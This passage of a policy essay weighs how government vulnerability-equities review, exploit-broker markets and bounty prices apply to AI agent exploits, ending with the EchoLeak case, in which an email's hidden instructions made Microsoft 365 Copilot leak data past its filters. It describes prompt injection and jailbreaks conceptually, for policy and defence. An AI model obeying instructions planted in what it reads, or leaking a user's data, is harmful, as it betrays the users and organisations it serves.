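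| Defensive | How likely are attackers to discover or obtain it? | Quite likely; many people try such wordings, and a paragraph is easy to copy |
| Defensive | How much do users rely on the product's security? | Heavily, where the agent can open everything |
| Defensive | How severe are the possible consequences? | Anything from a lost lunch menu to a lost defence contract, depending on the customer |
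| Defensive | What does an attacker gain? | Whatever the agent can read |
| Defensive | Will attackers work backwards from the patch? | With difficulty, because the repair stays on the developer's servers |
| Defensive | Will enough people install the patch to outweigh what it teaches attackers? | Customers have nothing to install |
| Defensive | Can settings or other measures reduce the risk? | Yes; customers can require human approval for outgoing files |
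| Defensive | Does existing guidance already reduce it? | Only for organisations that follow it |
| Defensive | If told, will the maker release an effective patch? | A quick filter is likely; a lasting repair is not |
| Defensive | How soon will systems get the patch, and how many never will? | Nearly all of them within days |
| Defensive | Can defenders detect attacks? | The developer might; the government mostly cannot |
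| Operational | Can the flaw support intelligence, cyber operations or evidence collection? | Yes, against anyone who uses this agent |
| Operational | What value has it shown? | None yet |
| Operational | What value might it have later? | Possibly a lot, if the wording keeps working |
| Operational | How effective is it in operations? | Fairly; one attempt in five fails, and a model update could break it |
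| Operational | Does it have special value against hackers or priority targets, or for protecting troops or civilians? | Only if those targets use this product |
| Operational | Are there other ways to get the same benefit? | Often; a legal order to the American developer may produce the same files |
| Operational | Would disclosure reveal sources or methods? | Little so far; much more once the NSA has used the wording |
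| Commercial | If the government's knowledge came out, would it harm relations with industry? | Yes; developers might give agencies less access to their models |
| International | Would it harm relations with other countries? | Yes, especially with allies whose ministries use the agent |

The board should disclose the flaw based on these answers. An attacker needs almost nothing to exploit it, the victims include the government's own staff, and the intelligence value is speculative. The case for disclosure would be less clear if the NSA were already using the flaw to read a hostile intelligence service's files. The review process is best at weighing risks against intelligence value in this way, and most of its questions apply as well to an agent as to a web browser.

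The questions about patches work less well. In the rule derived from EternalBlue, f is the share of later harm that disclosure removes. For Windows, f depended mostly on how many people installed a patch that worked, whereas a repair to a hosted agent reaches everyone but may not work. If half of all Windows users install a complete repair, f is 0.5. It is also 0.5 for the office agent if a filter reaches every customer but attackers can still do half as much damage by rewording the paragraph. The charter has several questions about installation but only one about whether the patch is effective, and it gives no guidance on judging a filter that blocks nine attacks in ten this week and four in ten by the summer. A board that treats any response from the developer as a patch will overestimate the benefit of disclosure. If it instead requires a complete repair, it will conclude that nobody can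 patch the flaw, and could then keep almost any prompt injection by arguing that reporting it is useless.

A report also achieves nothing if the developer rejects it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, point out that effective repair depends on whether vendors are willing to accept reports. A developer could dismiss the office-agent attack as another example of a limitation it has already acknowledged. The charter partly provides for a slow or unwilling developer. The agency that made the report must tell the secretariat, and the government may then take other steps, such as warning its own offices to turn off outgoing files.

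Counting the people at risk is hard even for conventional software. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that Microsoft may know how many direct customers use a piece of code but struggles to find out who has embedded it in medical devices or banking machines. With AI, the developer of the office agent can count its own accounts, and the company that supplies the model can count its business customers. But a travel company may have built a booking assistant on the same model with different tools. The hidden paragraph might also work on that assistant, and leak passports instead of contracts. To find out, the analyst would have to try the attack on each product, probably without permission.

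The developer of an AI agent may be able to see more of an attack than the victim can. The victim's records show a trusted agent sending an email, as it normally does, but the hidden paragraph passed through the developer's servers on the way to the model. If the government discloses the wording, the developer can search whatever records it has kept and may discover that someone else has been using the attack for months. Microsoft could not run such a search for EternalBlue, because it did not hold its customers' network traffic. The search would also reveal any American operation that used the same paragraph, so an agency that has used the exploit has more to lose by reporting it. But the exploit is also hard to keep secret, because every use sends the developer a copy.

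The most awkward problem is deciding what the flaw is. The board could treat it as this particular paragraph, which the developer can block in an afternoon, but the analyst may find another the same day. It could treat the flaw as a weakness in the product's design, which lets a stranger's text trigger the agent to send files. The developer could then require human approval or cut the link between reading mail and sending files, but either change would make the product less convenient. Or the board could treat the flaw as language models' general inability to separate instructions from data, which is already public and has no known fix. The answers about severity, patches and the number of products depend on which definition the board chooses, and the charter gives no rule for choosing.

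The second description, the weakness in the product's design, seems the most useful, since it gives the developer something to change and the change would also stop other wordings of the attack. The agency should still hand over the working paragraph, because a developer takes a demonstration more seriously than a general warning.

### Would the charter cover the flaw at all?

The board would see the office-agent attack only if it counted as a vulnerability under the charter. The definition covers a weakness in an information system or its components that someone could exploit, or that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. Its examples of components are security procedures, hardware design and internal controls. The flaw must also be newly discovered and not publicly known. It counts as publicly known if the maker is aware of it or information about it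 is in the public domain.

The charter then excludes four things:

- poor configuration of a device that sacrifices security for availability, ease of use or resilience
- misuse of a device's available features that makes it operate in a non-standard way
- misuse of engineering and configuration tools to change what a device does
- the discovery that a device or system has no security features by design

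An agency that wanted to keep the office-agent attack to itself could make a respectable argument from this list. The attacker merely gets the agent to use its existing features for reading mail and sending files in a way nobody intended. If the customer let the agent send files without approval, that was poor configuration. And if the NCSC is right that current models do not distinguish between instructions and data, the analyst has only discovered that the agent lacks a security feature.

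But this argument would exclude too much. SQL injection also misuses an available feature, and security engineers have treated it as a vulnerability for decades. Here, the agent delivered files to the sender of the email, who had no right to them. The word "device" and the mention of engineering tools suggest that the exclusions were meant mainly for industrial equipment, where an engineer's ordinary software can open a valve or stop a pump. The "no security features by design" exclusion also fits badly if the developer has installed filters and trained the model to ignore hidden instructions, because those are security features, even if weak.

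The requirement that the flaw be unknown is a bigger obstacle, because the outcome depends on how broadly the agency describes the flaw. The maker does not know about the specific paragraph, so that flaw can go to the board, but every developer knows about prompt injection in general. An agency could therefore avoid the review by describing its discovery broadly. It makes more sense to treat a new method that defeats a product's current defences as a new flaw, even if it belongs to an old family. Agencies already treat software this way, and would not call a new memory overflow in Windows "publicly known" because programmers have heard of memory overflows.

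Jailbreaks are harder to classify because the user is the attacker and may take no one's data, so it is unclear whether any confidentiality, integrity or availability has been lost. NIST's taxonomy lists misuse as an attacker's goal separate from those three. A lawyer could argue that a safeguard is an internal control and that getting past it damages the system's integrity. But typing a clever request into a chat window could also fairly be described as "misuse of available features". The charter probably covers the office-agent attack and may well not cover a jailbreak. How officials read it is not public.

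An agency can still use a flaw that falls outside the definition, but it need not tell the other nine members or review the decision after a year, and the flaw will not appear in any count. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, sees a similar gap in cryptography. He thinks the process is tilted toward secrecy and probably does not apply to attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He wrote two days after the NSA and other American agencies announced that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. According to him, only people with classified access can say whether the NSA already knew. Mathematical attacks and prompt injection both exploit a weakness in a method that many products share, while the charter is written for flaws in particular products.

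The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, has a definition that fits agents much better. It describes an AI security vulnerability as a weakness that a third party could exploit to subvert an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability without authorisation. The examples include data poisoning, model theft, attacks "designed to circumvent or degrade the safety, alignment, or access control mechanisms", and every attack in NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning.

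| Discovery | VEP charter | Warner bill |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden paragraph that makes the office agent send files | Probably covered | Covered |
| Jailbreak by a paying customer | Doubtful | Probably covered |
| Prompt injection as a general weakness of language models | Not covered, because it is publicly known | Covered |

The jailbreak is only "probably" covered because the bill refers to a third party, and a customer who jailbreaks the model is not a third party if the developer and the customer are the first two. A court or agency would probably reject this reading because it would defeat much of the purpose of listing attacks on safety mechanisms, but a few more words in the bill would remove the doubt.

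The definition applies only within the bill, so passing the bill would not in itself widen the VEP. It would, however, give the NSA more opportunities to find flaws in agents. Developers would have to give the agency's AI security centre access to a frontier model, including its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), at least 21 days before release. The NSA could then look for exploits on its own machines, where the developer cannot see the attempts. The bill would require the agency to share "relevant guidance" from its testing to help vendors reduce threats, which is weaker than a duty to report each flaw. If Congress passes the bill, it would make sense to adopt the same definition in the VEP charter, so that whatever the NSA finds before release at least goes to the board.

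### Should the process survive the flood?

Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argue that an AI-driven flood of vulnerabilities requires the United States to change how it decides which ones to keep for offensive operations. Daniel coordinated that process for Obama. They also recall that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some flaws because they were so dangerous, which suggests that the agency doesn't always want to keep everything.

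Healey had described the flood of flaws in July. In a 2014 test, an automated system called Mayhem found nearly 14,000 flaws in a popular version of Linux and narrowed them down to 250 that were new and deserved priority. Mayhem needed a specialist team and a supercomputer, but Healey writes that the latest models have made this power available to everyone. In a ProPublica story that Techdirt republished in August 2026, Renee Dudley and Doris Burke described a Microsoft meeting about Mythos. In April alone, the model had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, the company's collaboration software. That is about six times as many flaws as the American government disclosed in all of 2023.

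A process that gives ten agencies five business days to consider each flaw cannot handle so many flaws. If the government's own AI systems found 2,000 a year, every agency would have to respond to about eight new cases each working day. Even if the agencies disagreed about only a tenth of them, the board would face about 17 disputes at each monthly meeting. Officials would either approve recommendations without reading them or let cases pile up, which would in effect retain the undisclosed flaws. The annual review would also get harder every year, because a decision to keep a flaw for a year is worth much less when somebody else's AI may find it next week.

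States could respond to such volume by disclosing every flaw by default after a short period, without a vote. Civil liberties groups asked for this in 2016. Matt Tait and Dave Aitel, security consultants with intelligence backgrounds, called the reformers' demands "mindbogglingly terrible", according to Fortune. Levy argued more calmly for keeping a review in Britain. He said that if the NCSC stood apart from it, the intelligence services would still look for flaws, but defenders would have less chance to see them or influence what happened to them.

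The better objection today is that repair, rather than review, is the bottleneck. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for letting software makers find flaws with Mythos before attackers do. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reports that the programme had disclosed 2,300 flaws by September, of which 421 (18 per cent) had known patches. The true share may be higher, since makers do not always announce repairs and many of the reports were recent. But if Microsoft's engineers already have more bugs than they can fix, a government report that arrives in a week instead of a month will mostly wait in a longer queue, and more people will know of the flaw in the meantime. The government would give up the intelligence at once, though the public might not be safer for a year. Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for AI-found flaws that the law firm Wiley describes in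 *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), will have the same problem if reports come in faster than makers can act on them.

This objection supports helping developers with repairs and prioritizing the most dangerous flaws. It is a weaker reason for leaving the review process unchanged, because a board that cannot understand its cases cannot weigh them. It also applies less to a hosted agent, whose developer can block a particular wording within hours, although redesigning the product takes longer.

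Voting on every wording of an agent exploit would be a poor use of the board's time, even without a flood of submissions, because wordings are easy to produce and stop working without notice. The board could instead decide once whether to disclose each kind of weakness in each product, and order agencies to send new wordings straight to the developer unless it has made an exception. That would leave time for the few cases that need debate, such as a flaw in an agent that only a hostile army uses.

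## Operation Zero and the price of an exploit

Agencies buy exploits as well as find them, so keeping exploits secret also depends on the companies that sell them. In February 2026 a federal judge in Washington sentenced Peter Williams, a former general manager of an American exploit maker, to 87 months in prison for selling the company's tools to a Russian broker.

### The Williams case

According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams, an Australian, stole at least eight exploit components from his employer's secure network between April 2022 and August 2025. His employer meant to sell them only to the American government and select allies. Williams signed contracts with the broker worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and received $1.3 million. He continued the deals after the FBI interviewed him about the theft.

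The department's announcements name neither company. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* identified the employer as Trenchant, a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris, and the buyer as Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg. Williams had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate from around 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025).

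Prosecutors put the loss at 35 million dollars in the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* (October 2025), and the department later said that Williams had admitted to that figure. It probably began as his own estimate, since he had told the FBI that two of the tools alone cost Trenchant about that much. Zero Day reported that in May 2026 the court ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris 10 million dollars, on top of an earlier order for 1.3 million. He also agreed to forfeit 22 watches, some of them fake, and a house in Washington.

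On the day of the sentence, the Treasury and the State Department sanctioned Operation Zero's network, including its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. Baker McKenzie's *US sanctions Russian zero day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets* describes this as the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. The Treasury said the network had offered rewards for exploits against American-built software, according to MeriTalk's *Treasury sanctions Russian exploit broker Operation Zero*. It also said Operation Zero had resold some of the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. One of Zelenyuk's sanctioned associates is a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang that has attacked American hospitals with ransomware.

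Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection. Williams simply copied it to a portable hard drive, removed anything that pointed to him or the company, and sent it to the broker under the name John Taylor. In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had one of its components. Williams became general manager that month, and the company gave him oversight of its internal inquiry. The inquiry found no intrusion into the secure network, and Trenchant fired one of his subordinates. At some point Williams also discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, and he went on to sell at least one more tool.

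The case gives a rough idea of how much risk theft might add to rediscovery rates of 6 to 14 per cent a year. Outsiders don't know how many exploits Trenchant held, but if it held 100, losing eight in just over three years would add about two and a half percentage points to the yearly risk. A thief also delivers the exploit straight to someone who wants to use or resell it, whereas an independent finder may well report the flaw. An agency can't count on noticing a theft in time to reconsider disclosing the flaw. Trenchant discovered that something had leaked about two and a half years after Williams's first contract.

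The American review process offers little protection here, because an agency that had bought one of the eight tools under a non-disclosure agreement would not have had to submit it to the board. The court records don't identify the affected products, so outsiders can't tell whether their makers ever learned of the flaws. Williams's lawyer asked for a lighter sentence partly because the exploits were "commercial products" and not classified government tools. But private suppliers are a problem for the same reason, since they hold tools that matter to national security outside the government's own controls.

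Another case suggests how widely such tools can spread. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows a kit of 23 iPhone exploits through three groups of users in 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it against selected targets. By the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group had planted the same exploits on Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year Chinese criminals were using the whole kit on fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency. Google could not establish how the kit changed hands but suspects an active market in second-hand exploits. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) reports in *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* that L3Harris probably designed the tools. Nobody has shown publicly that Williams sold this kit.

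### How brokers do business

Brokers usually take a commission of about 15 to 17 per cent, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which collects some 150 prices from court records, leaks, journalism and brokers' own lists. AI agents compiled the paper, and it gets some dates wrong, including the date of Williams's sentence, so its figures are a rough guide.

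The price depends heavily on exclusivity, the seller's promise not to sell the same exploit to anyone else. In 2024 a seller on a criminal forum offered an exploit for Fortinet's remote-access software for about $30,000, or $60,000 for exclusive rights. Buyers pay extra because each additional user makes it more likely that a target will notice the attack and the maker will fix the flaw. But the promise is hard to enforce. A researcher can sell the same code twice under two names and may never get caught, and the broker can do the same.

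Brokers usually pay in stages, because an exploit can stop working the day after the sale. The buyer tests the exploit, pays part of the price if it works, and pays the rest over the following months if it still works. In 2013 Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, bought an exploit for the Flash video player for $45,000, paying half at first and the rest in two monthly instalments. Williams's last contract similarly promised $300,000 at the start and two later payments of $100,000, but the FBI confronted him with its evidence in August 2025, before the last payment was due. Instalments also discourage the seller from passing the exploit to someone careless, who might get the flaw noticed and fixed.

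Exploit sales often include maintenance. When a maker changes its product, the seller may be able to adapt the exploit or find a way around the fix. In one case, Williams agreed to provide at least three months of this support at $10,000 a month. An agency that buys from a broker may therefore be paying for a continuing relationship with someone it cannot identify.

### Advertised prices and actual sales

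Some brokers publish what they will pay. Zerodium, an American firm, started the practice in 2015. Crowdfense, based in Dubai, and Operation Zero later advertised much larger sums. The table compares some of their offers with documented sales from the compilation. "Zero-click" means the target doesn't have to tap or open anything.

| Date | Target | US dollars | Type of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Linux kernel | 50,000 | Sale to an American agency |
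| 2012 | iPhone | 250,000 | Sale to an American contractor |
| 2014 | Windows, for an attacker already on the machine | 95,000 | Sale to Hacking Team |
| 2016 | Locked iPhone 5C | 900,000 | Sale to the FBI |
| 2019 | Android phone, zero-click | up to 2.5 million | Zerodium's offer |
| 2022–2025 | Williams's eight components | 1.3 million in total | Payments by Operation Zero |
| 2023 | iPhone or Android phone, zero-click | up to 20 million | Operation Zero's offer |
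| 2024 | iPhone | 5 to 7 million | Crowdfense's offer |
| 2024 | Phone, through a text message, zero-click | up to 9 million | Crowdfense's offer |
| 2025 | iPhone and Android phone | 2.5 million | Operation Zero's revised offer |

Advertised prices are higher than sale prices partly because they are maximums. The top price is usually for a full chain, a set of exploits that together take complete control of an up-to-date phone and survive a restart, and few researchers have one to sell. A high offer is also free advertising and commits the broker to very little. According to the compilation, brokers have typically paid between 30 and 70 per cent of the advertised maximum.

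The compilation also divides Operation Zero's 20-million-dollar offer by the average of about 162,000 dollars that Williams received per exploit, and calls the 124-fold gap the most important data point in the market. The comparison is poor because Williams sold components of unknown types and was arrested before all his contracts had paid out. The contracts promised an average of about half a million dollars per tool. In December 2023 he signed one for 2 million dollars. The court papers describe that amount as consistent with a reward Operation Zero had advertised that September, so the broker promised a stranger the advertised price at least once.

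Documented sales are also biased, since most became public through a leak or a prosecution, and the deals that stayed secret may be the most expensive. With so few buyers and so little public information, an exploit has no single market price, and two agencies can value the same one very differently. The security researcher Charlie Miller, who made the 2007 Linux sale, had one offer of 80,000 dollars on the condition that the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and another agency offered him 10,000. He settled for 50,000 without the condition.

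### What would an agent exploit fetch?

None of the broker lists in the compilation includes an exploit against an AI agent or model. Brokers may still be buying them, since governments can request them privately, but there is no advertised price. The rewards that developers pay for reports give some idea of what researchers will accept. The table shows the top amounts that five programmes announced in 2024 and 2025. Mozilla runs 0din, which takes reports about many companies' models.

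| Programme | Top reward in US dollars | What earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 25,000 | A universal jailbreak of its safeguards against help with weapons |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 25,000 | The first universal jailbreak to get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten restricted biology and chemistry questions |
| Google, 2025 | 30,000 | An attack that makes an AI product act against its user, with a bonus for originality |
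| Microsoft, 2025 | 30,000 | A serious security flaw in its Copilot assistant |
| 0din, 2024 | 15,000 | A severe flaw in a language model |

A researcher could earn 30,000 dollars from Google's programme for making its agent leak a stranger's mail, but the programme excluded ordinary jailbreaks, such as making the agent swear. OpenAI offered up to 100,000 dollars for exceptional flaws in its systems generally, which suggests it valued a breach of its own infrastructure more than a jailbreak.

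Contest results suggest that ordinary agent exploits are cheap. In 2025 the security company Gray Swan and the British government's AI Security Institute offered $171,800 in prizes for attacking 22 AI agents. Entrants made about 1.8 million attempts and got the agents to break their rules more than 60,000 times, an average of less than three dollars per successful attack. That average is not a sale price, because the prizes rewarded the best contestants rather than each success. But a state that wants a prompt that works on some agent today can easily find someone to write one.

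Robust safeguards cost more to break. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to jailbreak a model behind a new set of classifiers. Over a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four got past all eight levels, only one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out 55,000 dollars, or about 15 dollars per hour of effort. People could win these prizes openly and legally, and a seller dealing secretly with a foreign intelligence service would probably want more.

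Criminals also charge for jailbreaks, usually by subscription. WormGPT, a chatbot without safeguards that appeared on criminal forums in 2023, cost 60 to 100 euros a month. In 2025, the security firm Cato Networks found that newer products under the same name ran on existing models, including xAI's Grok, with instructions that bypassed their safeguards. At 60 euros a month, a seller with 500 subscribers would take in 30,000 euros monthly, so a jailbreak that keeps working can earn a criminal more than any of the top rewards in the table.

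### Why lifespan matters so much

What a state should pay depends on how useful the access is and how long it lasts. Suppose an exploit gives access worth v a month, and q is the monthly chance that the developer repairs it. By the EternalBlue calculation, leaving out the harm to others, it is worth about:

v / q

If access is worth 100,000 dollars a month and lasts two years, q is 1 in 24, or about 4 per cent, and the exploit is worth 2.4 million dollars. If the same access lasts two weeks, it is worth 50,000. (In that case q is 2, an average of two repairs a month, so it is a rate and no longer a probability.)

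Two years is a conservative estimate for a software exploit, given the average of 6.9 years in the RAND study. There seems to be no comparable study of agent exploits, so two weeks is a guess. But if agent exploits tend to be short-lived, they will sell for far less than phone exploits, even when both give access to the same mail.

Other features of agent exploits lower the price further. The seller of a hidden paragraph has to show that it works, but a buyer who receives it for testing can keep it. A software exploit is also easy to copy, but its seller can at least disguise the code or limit what it does. Exclusivity is also worth less, because even an honest seller can't stop another contestant from thinking of the same trick.

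States could still get a lot from agents even if single exploits sold for little. Suppose a skilled researcher can write a new paragraph each time the developer blocks the last one. If a state keeps its access for two years this way, the access is again worth 2.4 million dollars in total, although no single paragraph is worth more than 50,000. States will probably prefer to employ such researchers or pay for a subscription, which is an old arrangement in this market. According to the compilation, the American firm Endgame was selling 25 zero-days a year for 2.5 million dollars in 2011.

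Some agent exploits could still sell for high prices on their own. A flaw in an agent that runs on a customer's own machines may stay open for years if the customer rarely updates it. A backdoor in a widely used downloadable model would be worth even more, because the developer cannot recall the copies. An exploit that works only briefly can also be valuable if it gives access to an important enough target. If a minister's mailbox is worth $1 million a month to a rival state, two weeks of access are worth about $500,000.

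### AI is lowering the cost of making exploits

The price of an exploit also depends on what it would cost the buyer to make one. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that AI agents had, in a single run, validated 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and written a patch for each. An attacker with an ordinary account on a machine could use any of these vulnerabilities to take full control of it.

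The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) describes how the system worked. Some agents identified code that an ordinary user can reach and searched it for possible flaws. Others tried to reproduce each flaw in a sandbox, then to write an exploit and a patch. Human researchers reviewed the results before reporting them to the Linux maintainers. The agents started with 2,308 possible flaws, reproduced 1,724 of them within 30 hours, and wrote 948 exploits that gave full control and 291 that leaked information. In June OpenAI had announced 24 full-control exploits from an earlier model.

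The run cost 1,213,430 dollars, or about 1,280 for each of the 948 exploits. Miller got 50,000 dollars for his Linux exploit, and Hacking Team paid 95,000 for a similar kind of exploit against Windows. The agents searched the code themselves, so the cost covers finding the flaws as well as exploiting them. But a third of the flaws were already under public discussion, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026). If that share applies to the 948 exploits, the run cost about 1,900 dollars for each exploit of a flaw that wasn't already under discussion.

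These figures understate the full cost because they cover only the use of the model, at OpenAI's own prices, and leave out staff and training. OpenAI also used a model it had not yet released, which an ordinary attacker could not have rented. An agency would want an exploit that works every time and leaves few traces, which takes more work than a demonstration. Still, these extra costs would have to be very large to bring the total near the old prices. AI can also write exploits for attackers who have no account on the target system. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had, on its own, written an exploit that takes full control of a FreeBSD file server over the network without a password.

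No state will pay $95,000 for an exploit that its own AI can make for a few thousand. States with the best models will therefore need brokers less, and brokers will sell mainly to governments and criminals without such models. Prices for these customers may stay high for some time, but they should fall as the models spread and as makers that run the same search fix many of the flaws first. Operation Zero's lower offer of 2025 came more than a year before the OpenAI run, so it is not evidence of this effect.

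For agents, the cost of an attack may fall even further. An attacker can test a hidden paragraph by emailing it to the agent and watching what it does, whereas testing a Linux exploit means setting up a machine and possibly crashing it. One AI can write thousands of variations while another checks which ones work. The main obstacle is that the developer of a hosted agent can see thousands of odd emails arriving. Attackers can reduce this risk by practising on a downloadable model and trying only the best paragraphs on the real target, though some of these will not work on it.

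### Do state buyers draw researchers away from disclosure?

A researcher who finds a valuable flaw can report it for a modest reward or sell it to a broker for much more. States have spent enough to make selling tempting. A leaked American budget for 2013 included 25.1 million dollars for the NSA's covert purchases of software vulnerabilities. At 40,000 to 250,000 dollars each, that would have bought roughly 100 to 600. The researcher could have reported any flaw that an agency buys for its own use.

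But most researchers seem not to sell to the highest bidder. The 2,679 serious flaws that Herr and colleagues examined were all reported to the makers, even though brokers advertised much larger sums for exploits against some of the same products. This is partly because a flaw is not yet an exploit, and many of those reports would have been worthless to a broker. Researchers also want to publish their work, avoid legal trouble and not help a government spy on journalists. State money probably has more influence on the few people who can build a full exploit chain, mostly through jobs. Trenchant's staff find flaws for a living, and Williams earned more than 2.25 million dollars there during the years he was stealing from it.

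Whether a developer can compete again depends on how long the exploit lasts. The table below uses the hypothetical example of access worth $100,000 a month. It assumes the state pays 30 to 70 per cent of the exploit's value and the broker keeps 15 per cent of that payment.

| Expected life | Value to the state | What the researcher receives |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 2.4 million | 610,000 to 1.4 million |
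| Six months | 600,000 | 150,000 to 360,000 |
| Two weeks | 50,000 | 13,000 to 30,000 |

The top rewards from AI developers are already competitive for an exploit that lasts two weeks, and they come without the risk of prison, although some programmes forbid the winner to publish. But they are far too low for an exploit that lasts six months. So if developers want to hear about the most durable flaws in their agents, such as a design weakness that many different wordings can exploit, they should pay much more for these than for a single wording. Apple has moved in this direction with phones. In October 2025 it doubled its top reward to 2 million dollars, and bonuses can take it above 5 million, which is in the range of Crowdfense's offers.

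A developer may still offer less for a flaw than its disclosure is worth to the public, because the developer suffers only part of the harm. In the first invented case in the EternalBlue table, disclosure was worthwhile unless the exploit produced intelligence worth more than $260 million a year. A $10 million reward would be a bargain for society in that case, but the hospitals and shipping companies that benefit most would not pay it. Governments therefore have a reason to contribute to rewards for flaws in widely used agents.

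In 2014 Dan Geer, then the security chief of In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital firm, proposed that the American government pay ten times any competing bid for a vulnerability and then make it public. Geer recognised that this works only if vulnerabilities are scarce enough to run out. OpenAI's results suggest it would be very expensive. If the competing bid for a Linux exploit were 50,000 dollars, the government would pay 500,000 for each one and 474 million for the output of that one 30-hour run.

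Makers would spend far less by searching for the flaws themselves. The whole OpenAI run cost about as much as 24 exploits at $50,000 each. AI developers can do the same with their agents, attacking them as often as they like before release without anyone else seeing the results. Rewards would then be most useful for the flaws that automated searches miss.

Higher rewards would not have stopped Williams from stealing the exploits, but if the makers of the affected products had been willing to pay "John Taylor" more than Operation Zero did, the flaws might have been repaired instead of resold. Companies would be reluctant to make such an offer, since they would be paying for stolen goods and giving other insiders a reason to steal.

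## Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude Code: agents as targets and tools of espionage

Two cases from 2025 suggest what an exploit against an AI agent could do for an intelligence service, though no broker advertises a price for one. Researchers found that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send a company's data to the email's sender, and hackers used prompts to make Anthropic's Claude Code attack about thirty organisations. The Copilot flaw endangered the agent's users, but hackers could use Claude Code against organisations that had never used AI.

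### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Outlook, Word, Teams and the other Office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the mail and files that the employee can open, adds the relevant passages to the model's input and writes an answer. Anyone who knows the employee's email address can add text to the material Copilot searches by sending an email.

The security firm Aim Security spent about three months examining Copilot and in January 2025 found an exploit it called EchoLeak. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot about a project's budget, for example, Copilot retrieves the email along with the company's own documents. It follows the instructions and puts confidential details into its answer in a form that makes the employee's software send them to the attacker. The answer doesn't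 mention the email, so the employee has no reason to suspect it.

This became known as the first zero-click attack on an AI agent, meaning that the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. But the employee does have to use Copilot, and *EchoLeak*, a case study of the flaw (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), assumes that the victim will at least occasionally ask it something during normal work. A spy could therefore choose whom to target, but not when the theft would happen or what the employee would be asking about.

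To guard against such attacks, Microsoft used a filter that looked for hidden instructions in incoming text and other controls meant to stop answers from carrying data out of the company. Reddy and Gujral describe how EchoLeak got past all of these defenses. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, who blamed the design of agents in general. He said they use trusted and untrusted data "in the same 'thought process'" and compared them to a person who does everything he reads.

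The programmer Simon Willison has a rule of thumb, the "lethal trifecta", that a system is open to this kind of theft if it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can influence, and can send data out. Willison (2025) applied it to EchoLeak. An office assistant that can't read the user's files or incoming mail is not much use, so Microsoft's best hope was to block the ways data could get out.

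EchoLeak could reach whatever the employee could read through Copilot, including emails, spreadsheets and chats. The published attack read data but did not alter it, so it was better suited to espionage than to sabotage. Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the American government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Officials on an equities board could easily disagree as much about an exploit's severity.

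Microsoft also gave EchoLeak a number in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. This supports the view that the charter of the American equities review covers a prompt injection against a particular product, such as the hypothetical attack on an office agent. If the product's maker catalogues such an attack as a vulnerability, an agency will find it hard to argue that the attack only misuses available features.

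### Report, repair and actual use

Aim reported the flaw privately to Microsoft's security response centre in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May, and completed the repair that month on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim waited until the repair was finished, then published its findings on 11 June, partly in the hope that companies with similar products would check them.

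Gruss told Goldman that five months was very long for a flaw like this. One reason for the delay was that the problem was so new that it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. The equities charter's questions about timing concern installation and don't cover this kind of delay.

Microsoft said that no customers had been affected, and there is no public evidence that anyone used EchoLeak outside the laboratory. Reddy and Gujral conclude that coordinated disclosure prevented harm. That is probably right, but Microsoft did not describe in its statement to Goldman how it had checked. Because the attack was designed to go unnoticed by victims, the lack of customer complaints is weak evidence that no one was affected. Microsoft's own records are better evidence, but only for the period they cover.

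### Is this kind of flaw closed?

Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, but researchers have since found other ways to make Copilot leak data, and at least one case predates EchoLeak. The table lists the cases whose report and repair dates are both known. It also includes ShadowLeak, which affected an OpenAI product, for comparison.

| Flaw | Product | Reported | Repaired | What the victim had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
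| Unnamed | Microsoft 365 Copilot | February 2024 | July 2024 | Click a link |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | Use Copilot normally |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT's research agent | June 2025 | August 2025 | Use the agent on a mailbox |
| CoSnitch | Microsoft Copilot | December 2025 | August 2026 | Open a link |
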